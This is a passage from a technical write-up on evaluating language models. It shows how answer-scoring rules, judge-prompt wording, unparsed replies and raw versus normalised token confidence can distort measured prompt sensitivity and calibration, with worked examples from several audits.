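Karmakar and Chatterjee had kept the full replies and rescored them in two ways. The first used a regex to search for phrases such as "Final answer: C", "the correct answer is C" and "Answer: C". If it found none, it looked for a letter standing alone in the last 150 characters, and failing that, it used the first character of the reply. This raised mean accuracy to 0.755. The second method added "Final answer:" to each stored reply and had the model generate one more letter, with constrained decoding limiting the choice to A, B, C or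 D. This gave a mean accuracy of 0.808.

| Model | Mean of the other four prompts | Step-by-step, original scorer | Step-by-step, regex | Step-by-step, forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.751 | 0.098 | 0.712 | 0.732 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.842 | 0.180 | 0.848 | 0.862 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.705 | 0.198 | 0.758 | 0.786 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.783 | 0.128 | 0.748 | 0.766 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.897 | 0.104 | 0.710 | 0.896 |
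| Mean | 0.796 | 0.142 | 0.755 | 0.808 |

The recovery ratio is the accuracy regained by a repair divided by the accuracy lost in the collapse. With one more decimal place in the means, the ratios are

$$\text{regex: }\frac{0.7552-0.1416}{0.7956-0.1416}=93.8\%, \qquad \text{forced letter: }\frac{0.8084-0.1416}{0.7956-0.1416}=102.0\%.$$

The first version of the audit, from May 2026, gave 102.7% for the forced letter, which is the average of the five models' recovery ratios. The current figure, 102.0%, is a ratio of averages. The first version already used a ratio of averages for the regex, so its two headline percentages were not comparable. The average of the models' ratios for the regex would have been 95.3%. Averaging the ratios gives every model equal weight, including Gemma-3-4B, which had the smallest drop and the highest recovery, at 116.0%.

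A ratio above 100% means only that the repaired accuracy is higher than the mean for the other prompts. Reasoning may have helped some models. Forcing a letter also turns an unfinished reply into a guess, and a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

The two repairs differ most on Qwen-2.5-7B, where the regex recovered 76.4% of the loss and the forced letter recovered 99.9%. In a minority of replies, the model repeated a letter, as in "B. B. B.", or reached the 256-token limit before finishing. The regex then extracted an early repeated letter instead of the intended answer. The forced letter avoided this problem because the model answered again after a new cue. An evaluator who used only the regex would have concluded that asking for reasoning lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy by nearly 19 points.

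Berriche and colleagues distinguish re-scoring, which applies a new rule to stored text, from re-generation, which produces new text. By this definition, applying the regex is re-scoring, but forcing a letter is re-generation because it adds words to the input and calls the model again. The forced-letter result therefore comes from a slightly different procedure, in which the model reasons first and then receives a separate request for a letter.

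The audit also used another scoring rule to identify the model's chosen letter when calculating confidence. It accepts a valid letter at the start of the reply and otherwise searches backwards for a letter standing alone. On the same stored replies, this rule gives accuracies from 0.472 to 0.712, a loss of between 5.9% and 43.0% of each model's accuracy under the same rule on the other prompts. The remaining loss may occur because the rule can mistake the article "A" for an option. No model falls below chance, so the scores look plausible and the error is easier to overlook than a complete collapse in accuracy.

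### How much prompt sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua and colleagues argue that the ARC-Challenge pattern is common, and that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier research is an artefact of scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, varying the wording, the way of asking for an answer and the labels (for instance, numbers instead of letters). For multiple-choice questions, they compared scoring by label probabilities, on the four open models, with scoring by a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on all seven.

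On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates when scored with label probabilities, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. Hua and colleagues also calculated the rank correlation between model rankings for each pair of templates, where 1 means the same order. Among the four open models, the average correlation rose from 0.30 with label probabilities to 0.92 with the judge. Replacing the judge with GPT-4o-mini barely changed the results.

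The text of the study also says that Gemma-2's accuracy with the judge varied over a range of 0.17, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation. For 12 values, the range is greatest relative to the standard deviation when one value is high, one is low and the other ten lie exactly in the middle. The range $R$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ then satisfy

$$\sigma^2=\frac{2(R/2)^2}{12}=\frac{R^2}{24}, \qquad R=\sqrt{24}\,\sigma\approx4.9\,\sigma.$$

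The study's table gives a mean of 0.9027 and a standard deviation of 0.0046, so the range can be at most about 0.023, not 0.17. The table is the better source because the results with the second judge closely match it.

In the study, one automatic rule written for the form of the answers was about as stable as a language model judge. For MATH, a set of mathematics problems with free-form answers, Hua and colleagues used a program that simplified expressions and checked whether they were equivalent. The rank correlation was 0.959 with this program and 0.965 with the judge.

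Some sensitivity remained even with the judge. On GPQA-Diamond, the rank correlation among the four open models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. People also marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from this benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers were consistently right or consistently wrong for only 52% of the questions, compared with 86% for ARC-Challenge. Rigid scoring can't explain the changes between right and wrong, because people marked the answers.

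Such changes can cancel out in the average. A template that makes five wrong answers right and five right answers wrong leaves accuracy the same. The 52% figure is also based on a strict test, because a question fails if even one of 12 templates changes its result. If each template independently had a 5% chance of changing a question's result, only about 54% of questions would stay the same under all 12. The figure comes from one model and 50 questions, so it shows that real changes occur but only roughly how common they are.

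### Judges are also sensitive to wording

The wording of a judge model's own prompt can also change its verdicts. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five judge models five wordings of each marking instruction, making 825 combinations of dataset, task, judge and wording. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 when the same wording was repeated. When the wording changed, kappa for judging whether answers were correct averaged 0.47, with individual judges ranging from 0.20 to 0.85.

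The wording also affected comparisons between models. Subasic and colleagues used a judge to rank four models by the correctness of their answers on SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Between pairs of wordings, 43.3% of the rank positions changed.

These correctness judges used a scale from 1 to 5, so a score could change from 4 to 3 even if the answer was still judged right. A judge that compares a reply with a stored letter has a simpler task. Binary judgements in the study matched the consensus of the five wordings in 94.7% of cases, but they concerned qualities such as whether a reply was interesting. Their chance-corrected agreement was also low, with averages between 0.26 and 0.39. The study therefore doesn't directly estimate how much the judge prompt's wording affects right-or-wrong marking against an answer key. Evaluators can measure this on their own benchmark by running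 the judge with a second wording on a sample of replies from every prompt variant.

### Replies that no scorer can mark

Some replies contain no usable answer, and dropping them can distort a comparison. On one task, Berriche and colleagues found that Gemma-4 gave only two parseable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct. Its accuracy was 100% under the benchmark's own rule, which excludes unparseable replies, but 0.2% over all questions.

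*A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) reports accuracy both over all questions and over scorable replies only. In one of its tests, models saw the options but replied in free text, and a matcher then linked each reply to an option. Qwen2.5-7B scored about 73% over all MMLU questions when the matcher was a language model, but about 59% when it was a program that looked for identical or similar text, partly because many replies remained unscored. A bare cue can also leave replies unscored.

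The main accuracy figure should count unscorable replies as wrong, with their share reported for each prompt variant. Excluding them does little harm only when they are very rare. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) could exclude them safely because its scorers found an answer in 101,977 of 102,048 replies.

### A procedure for checking the scorer

For every question and variant, the evaluator should save the exact input, the complete reply and the reason generation stopped. If the scorer reads probabilities, the evaluator should also save the label probabilities and the option mass. Saved replies can be re-scored without running the model again, but they can't supply text the model never produced. Berriche and colleagues describe a benchmark that stopped generation at the first line break. Qwen3.6's replies were empty because it produced a line break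 before its answer. Letting the model finish and removing its reasoning before scoring raised its accuracy by 85.9 points.

Next, the evaluator applies two scorers to the stored replies. They should work differently, like a regex and a judge, because two similar patterns are likely to miss the same answers. Both must mark every reply, because if the regex marks only the replies the judge leaves unmarked, the evaluator can't see where the two disagree.

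The results then go into a table with one row per variant. Here is an invented example with 500 questions.

| Variant | Both right | Both wrong | Only judge says right | Only regex says right | Regex accuracy | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 370 | 118 | 10 | 2 | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Step-by-step | 340 | 90 | 64 | 6 | 69.2% | 80.8% |

Reasoning lowers accuracy by 5.2 points when the regex scores the answers but raises it by 4.8 when the judge does. The two scorers disagree on 70 answers under the step-by-step prompt and only 12 under the reference. Pooling the variants would give a disagreement rate of 8.2% and hide this imbalance.

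The evaluator should read the disagreements without knowing which scorer gave which verdict. Suppose the model clearly chose the right option in 60 of the 64 step-by-step replies that only the judge accepted, and the judge wrongly accepted the other four. Suppose also that in the six replies that only the regex accepted, the model mentioned the right letter but then rejected it. The corrected accuracy is then 400 out of 500, or 80.0%. If the judge was right about all 12 disagreements under the reference prompt, that prompt's accuracy stays at 76.0% and the step-by-step prompt gains 4.0 points.

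If there are too many disagreements to read, the evaluator can read a random sample from each variant. They should also read some replies on which the scorers agree, since both scorers may have made the same mistake. If the evaluator then changes the regex or the judge's instructions, they have to apply the new rule to every variant, not just the one where the problem appeared.

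## Measuring confidence so that prompts can be compared

After the scorer marks each answer right or wrong, the evaluator still needs a confidence value for it. Some ways to get this value make a new prompt appear to change calibration when it has only changed how the reply begins.

### Raw and normalised token confidence

Suppose that after one prompt the model gives the labels A to D probabilities of 0.06, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 as the next token, and the remaining 0.90 to "The". Karmakar and Chatterjee compare two ways of turning such probabilities into a confidence. Let $\ell^*$ be the label of the model's answer, $\mathcal{L}$ the set of valid labels, and $P(\ell)$ the probability that the reply begins with label $\ell$. Then

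$$\hat{p}_{\text{raw}}=P(\ell^*), \qquad \hat{p}_{\text{norm}}=\frac{P(\ell^*)}{\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}}P(\ell)}.$$

If the answer is A, raw confidence is 0.06. Normalised confidence is 0.06/0.10 = 0.60, which is the probability of A given that the reply begins with one of the four labels.

Now suppose a second prompt raises the four probabilities to 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. The ratios between them are the same as before, but the model no longer tends to start with "The". If every question follows this pattern and 60% of the answers are right under both prompts, raw ECE falls from 0.54 to zero, while normalised ECE is zero under both. An evaluator who used raw confidence would report a large gain in calibration, although the second prompt has only made the model begin with an answer letter.

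Normalisation is therefore the better default for comparing prompts. The evaluator should still report the option mass, which is the denominator and is only 0.10 under the first prompt.

The choice between raw and normalised confidence can also change AUROC, because option mass differs between questions and dividing by it can change how they rank. If the chosen label has probability 0.06 out of an option mass of 0.10 on one question and 0.30 out of 0.60 on another, raw confidence is higher on the second question, but normalised confidence is higher on the first (0.60 against 0.50).

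Normalised confidence also depends on the number of labels. The most probable of $K$ labels always has a normalised confidence of at least $1/K$, which is 0.5 with two labels and 0.1 with ten. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend normalisation for comparing tasks with different numbers of labels, but it doesn't remove this difference.

Inference software usually returns only the most probable tokens, so a label can be missing from the sum. If D were missing in the first example, normalised confidence would be 0.67 instead of 0.60. The audit's window of the 200 most probable tokens contained every valid label for 99.3% of MNLI items but only 78.6% of MMLU-Pro items. The missing labels had very little probability, so they barely affected the audit's results. An evaluator using a much smaller window should check again whether missing labels affect the results.

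### How much normalisation changed the audit's results

Karmakar and Chatterjee computed token ECE with both raw and normalised confidence in all 125 cells of the five primary models. The two values differed by 0.149 on average (95% confidence interval 0.118 to 0.184), and by more than 0.20 in 30 cells. The difference was largest for Mistral-7B on SST-2 with the changed output format, where the same answers looked very badly calibrated with raw confidence (ECE 0.891) and well calibrated with normalised confidence (ECE 0.066).

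The size of the difference depended on the prompt.

| Variant | Mean difference in ECE | Median | Cells above 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three solved examples | 0.247 | 0.204 | 52% |
| Step-by-step reasoning or new output format | 0.173 | 0.100 | 24% |
| Baseline | 0.135 | 0.028 | 24% |
| Bare cue | 0.107 | 0.047 | 16% |
| Instruction moved | 0.085 | 0.056 | 4% |

Switching from raw to normalised confidence can change which prompt looks best calibrated, because the differences are unequal. The table gives absolute differences, so it doesn't show whether ECE rose or fell. Normalisation can only raise the confidence in a given label, so it tends to lower ECE where raw confidence was too low and raise it where the model was overconfident.

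Karmakar and Chatterjee's suggestion that the model spreads probability over the letters in the solved examples can't fully explain why the three-shot figure is large. Those letters are valid labels, so their probability is part of the denominator and lowers the raw and normalised figures alike. Only probability outside the label set, such as on a space or line break before the letter, can make the two figures differ. Listing the most probable tokens for a few items would show where that probability went.

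These figures also contain a scoring error. The audit's rule for finding the chosen letter accepts replies such as "The correct answer is C", but its stricter accuracy rule marks them wrong even when C is correct. The calculation then treats the model's confidence in C as confidence in a wrong answer.

Using one definition of the answer for both purposes reduces the mean difference between raw and normalised ECE from 0.149 to 0.114, and the median from 0.065 to 0.017. The choice of formula then hardly matters in most cells, but ECE still changes by more than 0.20 in 23 of the 125. The largest change, 0.894, is for Mistral-7B on SST-2 with three solved examples. Karmakar and Chatterjee don't break down the corrected results by variant, so the table above shows where the problem is likely to be worst, but not its exact size.

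### Holding the answer fixed while the prompt changes

Two prompts usually produce different answers to some questions, even when the formula and the definition of the answer stay the same. A change in ECE may then come from a change in the model's confidence, in its answers, or in both.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, separated a prompt's effect on confidence from its effect on the answer by keeping each answer and changing only the text before it. They tested five instruct models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on each of four question sets. Each model first answered under a prompt that asked for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. The researchers stored the answer, the stated probability and whether the answer was correct. They then placed the same answer after other prompts and had the model compute the answer's probability there,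 without generating any new text.

The answers were short free text, often several tokens long, so token confidence was the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For an answer $\hat{a}$ with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$ after the text $x$,

$$c(\hat{a}\mid x)=\Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(t_i\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Bigr)^{1/n}.$$

An answer whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 gets a confidence score of $\sqrt{0.45}$, or about 0.67. Taking the root stops long answers from scoring low just because they have more tokens.

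Mean token confidence was 0.149 when the answers were scored after a plain question followed by "Answer:", and 0.732 when they were scored after the prompt that had originally produced them. AUROC rose from 0.568, little better than chance, to 0.757, and it rose in all 20 combinations. The answers and verdicts were identical, so the change must come from the confidence scores. Simple rescaling can't explain it, because that would have left the order of the answers, and therefore AUROC, unchanged.

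This also affects comparisons between types of confidence. The stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout. They ranked answers better than token confidence measured after the plain question, but worse than token confidence measured after the original prompt.

To find out which part of the prompt mattered, Kim and Kang built it up in steps. They paired each of four prompts with each of two opening words for the model's reply, "Answer:" and "Guess:".

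| Text of the prompt | Mean confidence, "Answer:" | Mean confidence, "Guess:" | AUROC, "Answer:" | AUROC, "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.185 | 0.229 | 0.549 | 0.611 |
| With an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.582 | 0.722 | 0.719 |
| Full prompt without the request for a probability | 0.608 | 0.663 | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| Full prompt | 0.612 | 0.732 | 0.709 | 0.757 |

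The instruction to give a short guess accounts for most of the change in AUROC, which rises by 0.208 from the top-left to the bottom-right corner of the table. Adding the instruction raises AUROC by 0.173 if the reply opens with "Answer:" and by 0.109 if it opens with "Guess:". These gains differ because the edits interact, so the instruction's share of the total rise can't be given as a single percentage.

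A likely reason, as in the example with "The", is that a model might begin with a full sentence after a bare question, which makes a short answer improbable even if the model would have reached it. Token confidence then partly measures how natural the short form is after that prompt. The multiple-choice version of the experiment fits this explanation. Both prompts asked for only a letter, and the gap in ECE between verbal and token confidence changed by only 0.027 on average in four of the five models. The exception was Qwen3.5-9B, whose gap changed by 0.343 on one dataset and 0.148 on the other. A shared letter-only instruction reduces the problem but may not remove it.

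Fixing the answer also has a weakness. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so an answer tends to get high confidence after the prompt that produced it. Kim and Kang checked this with a second set of answers, which the models produced when told to give only a short guess. After the plain question, the two sets had almost the same mean confidence. After the full prompt, the answers from that prompt averaged 0.187 higher than the second set. Part of the rise from 0.149 to 0.732 therefore comes from using answers that the full prompt produced. But the AUROC of the second set also rose, from 0.573 after the plain question to 0.730 after the full prompt, which had not produced those answers.

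An evaluator can use the same idea to split any comparison between two prompts. Let $E(i,j)$ be the ECE, or the AUROC, of the answers from prompt $i$ when the evaluator reads their confidence after prompt $j$. Then

$$E(2,2)-E(1,1)=\underbrace{[E(1,2)-E(1,1)]}_{\text{same answers, new confidence}}+\underbrace{[E(2,2)-E(1,2)]}_{\text{new answers}}.$$

In Kim and Kang's AUROC figures, for example, with the short-guess instruction as prompt 1 and the full prompt as prompt 2, $E(1,1)$ is 0.775, $E(1,2)$ is 0.730 and $E(2,2)$ is 0.757. An ordinary comparison of $E(1,1)$ with $E(2,2)$ finds a drop of only 0.018. That drop combines a fall of 0.045 from measuring confidence in the same answers after a different prompt with a rise of 0.027 from the new answers. The two sets of questions were not quite identical, so this is more an illustration than a precise estimate. Swapping the roles of the prompts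 can also give a different split, and an evaluator who has all four values of $E$ should report both splits.

The extra cost is small. Each answer needs one more pass through the model per prompt, and no new text.

### Verbal confidence in the audit

An evaluator can't compare token confidence under one prompt with verbal confidence under another, because the two measures are only weakly correlated. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared them on eight classification tasks, using models from three families, and found an average correlation of 0.135 across individual questions.

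Karmakar and Chatterjee found the largest disagreement on MMLU-Pro, the hardest of their datasets. ECE for both measures appears below, along with the difference between mean verbal confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Verbal confidence minus accuracy | Token ECE | Verbal ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.157 | 0.784 | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.673 | 0.315 | 0.673 |
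| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.608 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.227 | 0.600 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.275 | 0.707 | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Every model's verbal confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above its accuracy and 25 to 60 points above its token confidence. For four of the five models, verbal ECE equals the gap between verbal confidence and accuracy to within rounding, so practically all of the verbal calibration error is overconfidence.

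Another table in the audit gives somewhat different gaps between verbal and token ECE for the same request, for instance 0.490 instead of 0.582 for Mistral-7B. Karmakar and Chatterjee don't explain the discrepancy. In both tables, verbal ECE is higher than token ECE for every model.

These figures are of little use for comparing prompts, because each row averages two or three variants. Those variants are drawn from the baseline, the moved instruction and the bare cue, and no row includes the three-shot or step-by-step prompts.

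On the four easier datasets, the gap between verbal and token ECE was usually near zero or negative. We would expect this from a model that outputs high confidence on every question. If it always outputs 0.9, its ECE is zero on a dataset where its accuracy is 90% and 0.65 on one where its accuracy is 25%. A prompt that raises such a model's accuracy will also improve its verbal calibration, even if its stated confidence doesn't change.

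*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that, in two instruct models with 3 billion parameters, the high confidence numbers come from a small group of components in the middle and later layers. Adjusting these components while the model stated its confidence lowered Llama-3.2-3B's verbal ECE on a set of factual questions from 0.570 to 0.020. The model had already given its answers, so the improvement came entirely from how it reported its confidence.

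### Replies without a number

The audit's follow-up request was for the model to reply with only a decimal, such as 0.8. A program then searched the reply for a number, and the verbal parse rate is the share of replies in which it found one. For Mistral-7B, this rate depended heavily on the prompt before the follow-up request.

| Dataset | Baseline | Instruction moved | Three solved examples | Bare cue |
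|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.002 | 0.942 | 0.940 | 0.988 |
| MNLI | 0.046 | 0.346 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| AG News | 0.006 | 0.366 | 0.866 | 0.994 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.206 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 1.000 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.424 | 0.996 | 0.286 | 0.952 |

On SST-2, the program extracted a confidence from 1 of 500 replies under the baseline and from 494 of 500 under the bare cue, although the request for confidence was the same. The model nearly always states a number after some prompts and almost never after others, so the average parse rate of 0.66 across all 20 cells could be misread as a general tendency to omit the number.

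Karmakar and Chatterjee don't report what the unparsed replies contained. On the two reasoning datasets, only the baseline of these four templates asks for just the letter, and the model may have kept following that instruction in the next turn. The eight-token limit may also have cut off replies that opened with a phrase such as "My confidence in this answer is". Reading 20 of the unparsed replies would probably show the cause.

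Dropping the unparsed replies biases the result if the model leaves out the number more often on some kinds of question. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Under one prompt it states a confidence of 0.9 every time, so its ECE is 0.30. Under another it gives the same answers but states 0.9 on only 50 questions, of which it got 45 right. ECE over those 50 replies is zero. The improvement comes entirely from dropping the other 50 replies, which contain 35 of the 40 wrong answers.

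The Brier score makes it possible to calculate how much the missing replies could matter. If $r$ is the parse rate and $B$ the Brier score of the parsed replies, each missing reply would have added a penalty between 0 and 1. The score over all replies therefore lies between

$$rB \quad \text{and} \quad rB+(1-r).$$

With a parse rate of 0.80 and a score of 0.20, the range is 0.16 to 0.36. If the ranges for two prompts overlap, the missing replies alone could explain the difference between them.

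Karmakar and Chatterjee excluded every cell with a parse rate below 0.80 from their averages of verbal calibration. Moving this threshold to 0.70 or 0.90 changed the overconfidence on MMLU-Pro by at most 0.020, so the finding there doesn't depend on the exact threshold. But when a threshold removes different prompts for different models, the models' averages cover different sets of prompts.

Before comparing two prompts, it is better to recover any missing confidence numbers. The evaluator can repeat the confidence request with a longer token limit, as long as the change applies to every variant. The evaluator should then compare the prompts on the questions for which the model gave a number under both, and report both parse rates beside the result. This scores both prompts on the same questions, though these may still be easier than the full set.

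### Asking for confidence in another way

Karmakar and Chatterjee repeated the audit, this time asking for a percentage between 0% and 100%. More of Mistral-7B's baseline replies then contained a number, and the parse rate rose from 0.002 to 0.324 on SST-2 and from 0.206 to 0.776 on ARC-Challenge. According to the audit's caption, ARC-Challenge passed the 0.80 threshold, but the printed rates for all five datasets are below it.

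On MMLU-Pro, every model was still overconfident when it answered in percentages, and for four of the five, overconfidence changed by less than 0.10. Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 0.600 to 0.316, but that drop reflects both the switch to percentages and a change in which variants were counted. The first figure is an average over three variants, and the second comes from the only variant that still passed the threshold.

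Verbal confidence looks far more stable in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), by Xia, Ulmer and colleagues. They gave 11 models ten versions of an instruction to answer briefly, then asked for a confidence with the same request each time. For each question they kept only the versions that led to an answer with the same meaning as the first, which is another way to hold the answer fixed. Their robustness score is 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidence across versions, averaged over questions. Verbal confidence scored 0.986, or an average standard deviation of 0.014. A form of token confidence scored 0.94 to 0.95, so it varied about four times as much.

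The disagreement with the audit is smaller than it looks. All ten instructions were mild rewordings, such as "Answer the question with minimal words" and "Provide an answer with minimal words for the question". No prompt added examples, asked for reasoning or left out the instruction. The models were also generally larger, with up to 123 billion parameters.

The average also hides some extreme cases. When Xia and colleagues asked a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model which element has the symbol Ti, it gave equivalent answers under all ten instructions, but its stated confidence was 1.00 after five of them and 0.00 after the other five.

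Confidence scores can be stable without being informative. A model that always states 0.95 would get a perfect robustness score. In the same study, verbal confidence changed by only 0.03 to 0.08 more between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones. On PopQA, a set of questions about less well-known facts, its robustness was 0.98 but its ECE was 0.61.

Rewording the request for confidence had a larger effect than rewording the task. Across seven requests, average robustness fell to 0.913, so the standard deviation was about six times as large. The requests used different scales and words for confidence, and two offered a list of phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain". One request, as printed, changed both the word for confidence and the scale, from 0–1 to 0–10, so part of the variation may not come from wording.

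Kale (2026), in *Look It Up*, tested a milder change by asking GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a confidence between 0 and 1 in two different wordings on 100 factual questions. The correlation between the confidences from the two wordings was 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude without web search, and 0.84 and 0.86 with it.

These correlations are high, but they don't show whether the level of confidence stayed the same. If the second wording had lowered every number by 0.2, the correlation would be 1 and ECE could still change by 0.2. Checking whether calibration is stable also requires the mean confidence and ECE under each wording. Kale reports verbal ECE for only one wording, and it was between 0.08 and 0.14 for four commercial models without web search. The audit's small models did much worse, but on a harder task, MMLU-Pro.

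The wording of an answer can also affect the stated confidence, even when the meaning stays the same. Kim and Kang tested this by supplying an answer and letting the model write only the probability. On a trivia dataset, the models stated a confidence 0.114 higher for the reference form of a correct answer than for another accepted form. A prompt that makes a model answer "the Sun" instead of "C" could therefore change its verbal confidence without changing the model's knowledge. Supplying one fixed form of the answer under every prompt removes this difference. Supplying an answer has little effect of its own, since giving a model its own answer back changed mean confidence by at most 0.022.

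### Settings to fix before the comparison

**Scoring context.** The evaluator should record the exact input, where the answer begins in it, and which prompt produced the answer. A correction for miscalibration is valid only for the context in which it was fitted. Kim and Kang fitted such a correction under one prompt and applied it to the same answers under another. In all 20 combinations, the Brier score was worse than with a correction fitted under the second prompt, by 0.049 to 0.149 on average.

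For multiple-choice questions, evaluators should report normalised confidence as the main figure, with the raw confidence and the option mass beside it. The set of valid labels has to be the same for every prompt. For free-text answers, evaluators need to state how they combined the token probabilities.

**Correctness rule.** The confidence must be for the same answer that the scorer marks. The marking rule can matter more under one prompt than another. Kim and Kang replaced a lenient rule, which accepted any answer containing the stored one, with an exact match, and mean accuracy fell from 0.493 to 0.387. The gap in ECE between verbal and token confidence changed by 0.181 with the plain question but by only 0.005 with the full prompt. With the plain question, token confidence had mostly been below accuracy, so the drop in accuracy brought the two closer together. With the full prompt, both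 types of confidence were already too high, and their calibration worsened by a similar amount.

**Bins.** The number of bins had little influence in Kim and Kang's comparison. With anything from 5 to 50 bins, the better-calibrated type of confidence differed between the two contexts in 8 of the 20 combinations. The bin boundaries need more care when models state round numbers, which can fall exactly on a boundary. Suppose half the answers have a confidence of 0.90 and are all right, while the other half have 0.95 and are right 80% of the time. If 0.90 belongs to the top bin, the first group's underconfidence partly cancels the second group's overconfidence, and ECE is 0.025. If 0.90 belongs to the bin below, the two groups are scored separately and ECE is 0.125.

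Kim and Kang's averages show why ECE alone is not enough to compare prompts. Mean token ECE was almost the same after the plain question (0.309) and the full prompt (0.308). But token confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the plain question and above it in all 20 after the full prompt, and AUROC rose by 0.189. Mean confidence minus accuracy shows the switch from underconfidence to overconfidence, and AUROC shows that confidence became better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

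## Moving the instruction

An instruction such as "Is this review positive or negative?" can go before the review or after it. Both orders read naturally, and evaluation reports rarely mention which one they used. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's 2026 audit, accuracy on two of the five datasets was far lower with the moved instruction than with the other templates, and they present this as their main result.

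### The drop on SST-2 and AG News

They compared the moved template with the mean of three others (the baseline, the three-shot template and the bare cue) on the same 500 questions. The table shows the results for the five primary models.

| Model | Dataset | Instruction moved | Mean of the other three | Drop | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | AG News | 0.276 | 0.747 | 0.471 | 0.422 to 0.519 |
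| Phi-4-mini | AG News | 0.474 | 0.818 | 0.344 | 0.295 to 0.389 |
| Gemma-3-4B | AG News | 0.338 | 0.787 | 0.449 | 0.395 to 0.501 |
| Mistral-7B | AG News | 0.416 | 0.739 | 0.323 | 0.267 to 0.375 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | AG News | 0.660 | 0.892 | 0.232 | 0.192 to 0.275 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SST-2 | 0.620 | 0.842 | 0.222 | 0.173 to 0.271 |
| Phi-4-mini | SST-2 | 0.860 | 0.921 | 0.061 | 0.034 to 0.088 |
| Gemma-3-4B | SST-2 | 0.488 | 0.923 | 0.435 | 0.387 to 0.479 |
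| Mistral-7B | SST-2 | 0.434 | 0.884 | 0.450 | 0.405 to 0.497 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | SST-2 | 0.832 | 0.897 | 0.065 | 0.041 to 0.089 |

Accuracy fell in all ten cells, by 0.061 to 0.471, and the models' ranking changed. On MNLI, where the input is a pair of sentences, only two of the five models showed a clear drop. On the two reasoning benchmarks, changes in accuracy ranged from -0.063 to +0.043. The 0.063 drop is as large as Phi-4-mini's drop on SST-2, which Karmakar and Chatterjee count as an effect, but they describe the effect on the reasoning benchmarks as absent.

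They suggest that a single sentence, once separated from its instruction, could be something to classify or something to continue, while the purpose of a longer question is clear from its text. They say they did not test this explanation.

### Is position the cause?

Karmakar and Chatterjee say that the other three templates keep the instruction next to the question. But the bare cue has no instruction, and the three-shot template, at least in its printed reasoning version, puts the examples between the instruction and the question. The template that moves the instruction is also worded differently. The drop is therefore the difference between one template and a mix of three that differ from it in more than the instruction's position.

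The averaging did not create the drop, however. The audit also gives each model's spread over the same four templates, which is 0.500 for Mistral-7B on SST-2. Suppose one of the other three templates had scored below the moved template's 0.434. The remaining two could then have scored at most 0.934, and the mean of the three would be no higher than 0.767. The actual mean is 0.884, so the moved template must have been the worst of the four, and the best must have scored 0.934. The same calculation shows that the moved template came last in all ten cells. It also gives a minimum for the other three on this dataset:

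$$3\times0.884-2\times0.934=0.784.$$

The bare cue is one of those three, so Mistral-7B classified at least 78% of the reviews correctly with no instruction, but only 43% when the instruction was moved. This counts against the suggested explanation, because removing the instruction should make the text even more ambiguous than moving it does.

A score of 78% also suggests that the bare-cue prompt listed the possible labels, since the cue alone would not define the task. Karmakar and Chatterjee say the moved template places both the instruction and the label list before the input. If the other classification templates list the labels after the text, this template moves the choices as well as the instruction. On the reasoning benchmarks, every template keeps the options after the question. That difference could explain why performance dropped most on classification, regardless of input length,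 but confirming this would require the classification templates, which were not printed.

The lowest scores raise another doubt. SST-2 has two nearly balanced classes, so guessing, or always giving the same label, would score about 0.5. With 500 questions, the standard error of such a score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{500}}\approx0.022,$$

which puts Mistral-7B's 0.434 about three standard errors below chance. Llama-3.2-3B's 0.276 on AG News is close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four topics. A likely reason, though only an inference, is that some replies were not valid labels and the scorer marked them wrong. If Mistral-7B's valid replies were as accurate as under the other templates, about half its replies would have to be invalid to explain the whole drop, since 0.434/0.884 is 0.49. A model that mixed up the two labels could also score below chance.

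Such failures seem to occur in the audit's SST-2 results. The distilled DeepSeek model's accuracy spread is 0.916, so at least one template gave it an accuracy of 0.084 or less on a two-way task. Karmakar and Chatterjee don't say which template.

One result suggests the opposite. When replies begin with something other than a label, raw and normalised ECE usually differ, but the difference was smallest for the moved template. This is weak evidence because very different confidences can give the same ECE. For example, with an accuracy of 0.45, a raw confidence of 0.05 and a normalised confidence of 0.85 both give an ECE of 0.40.

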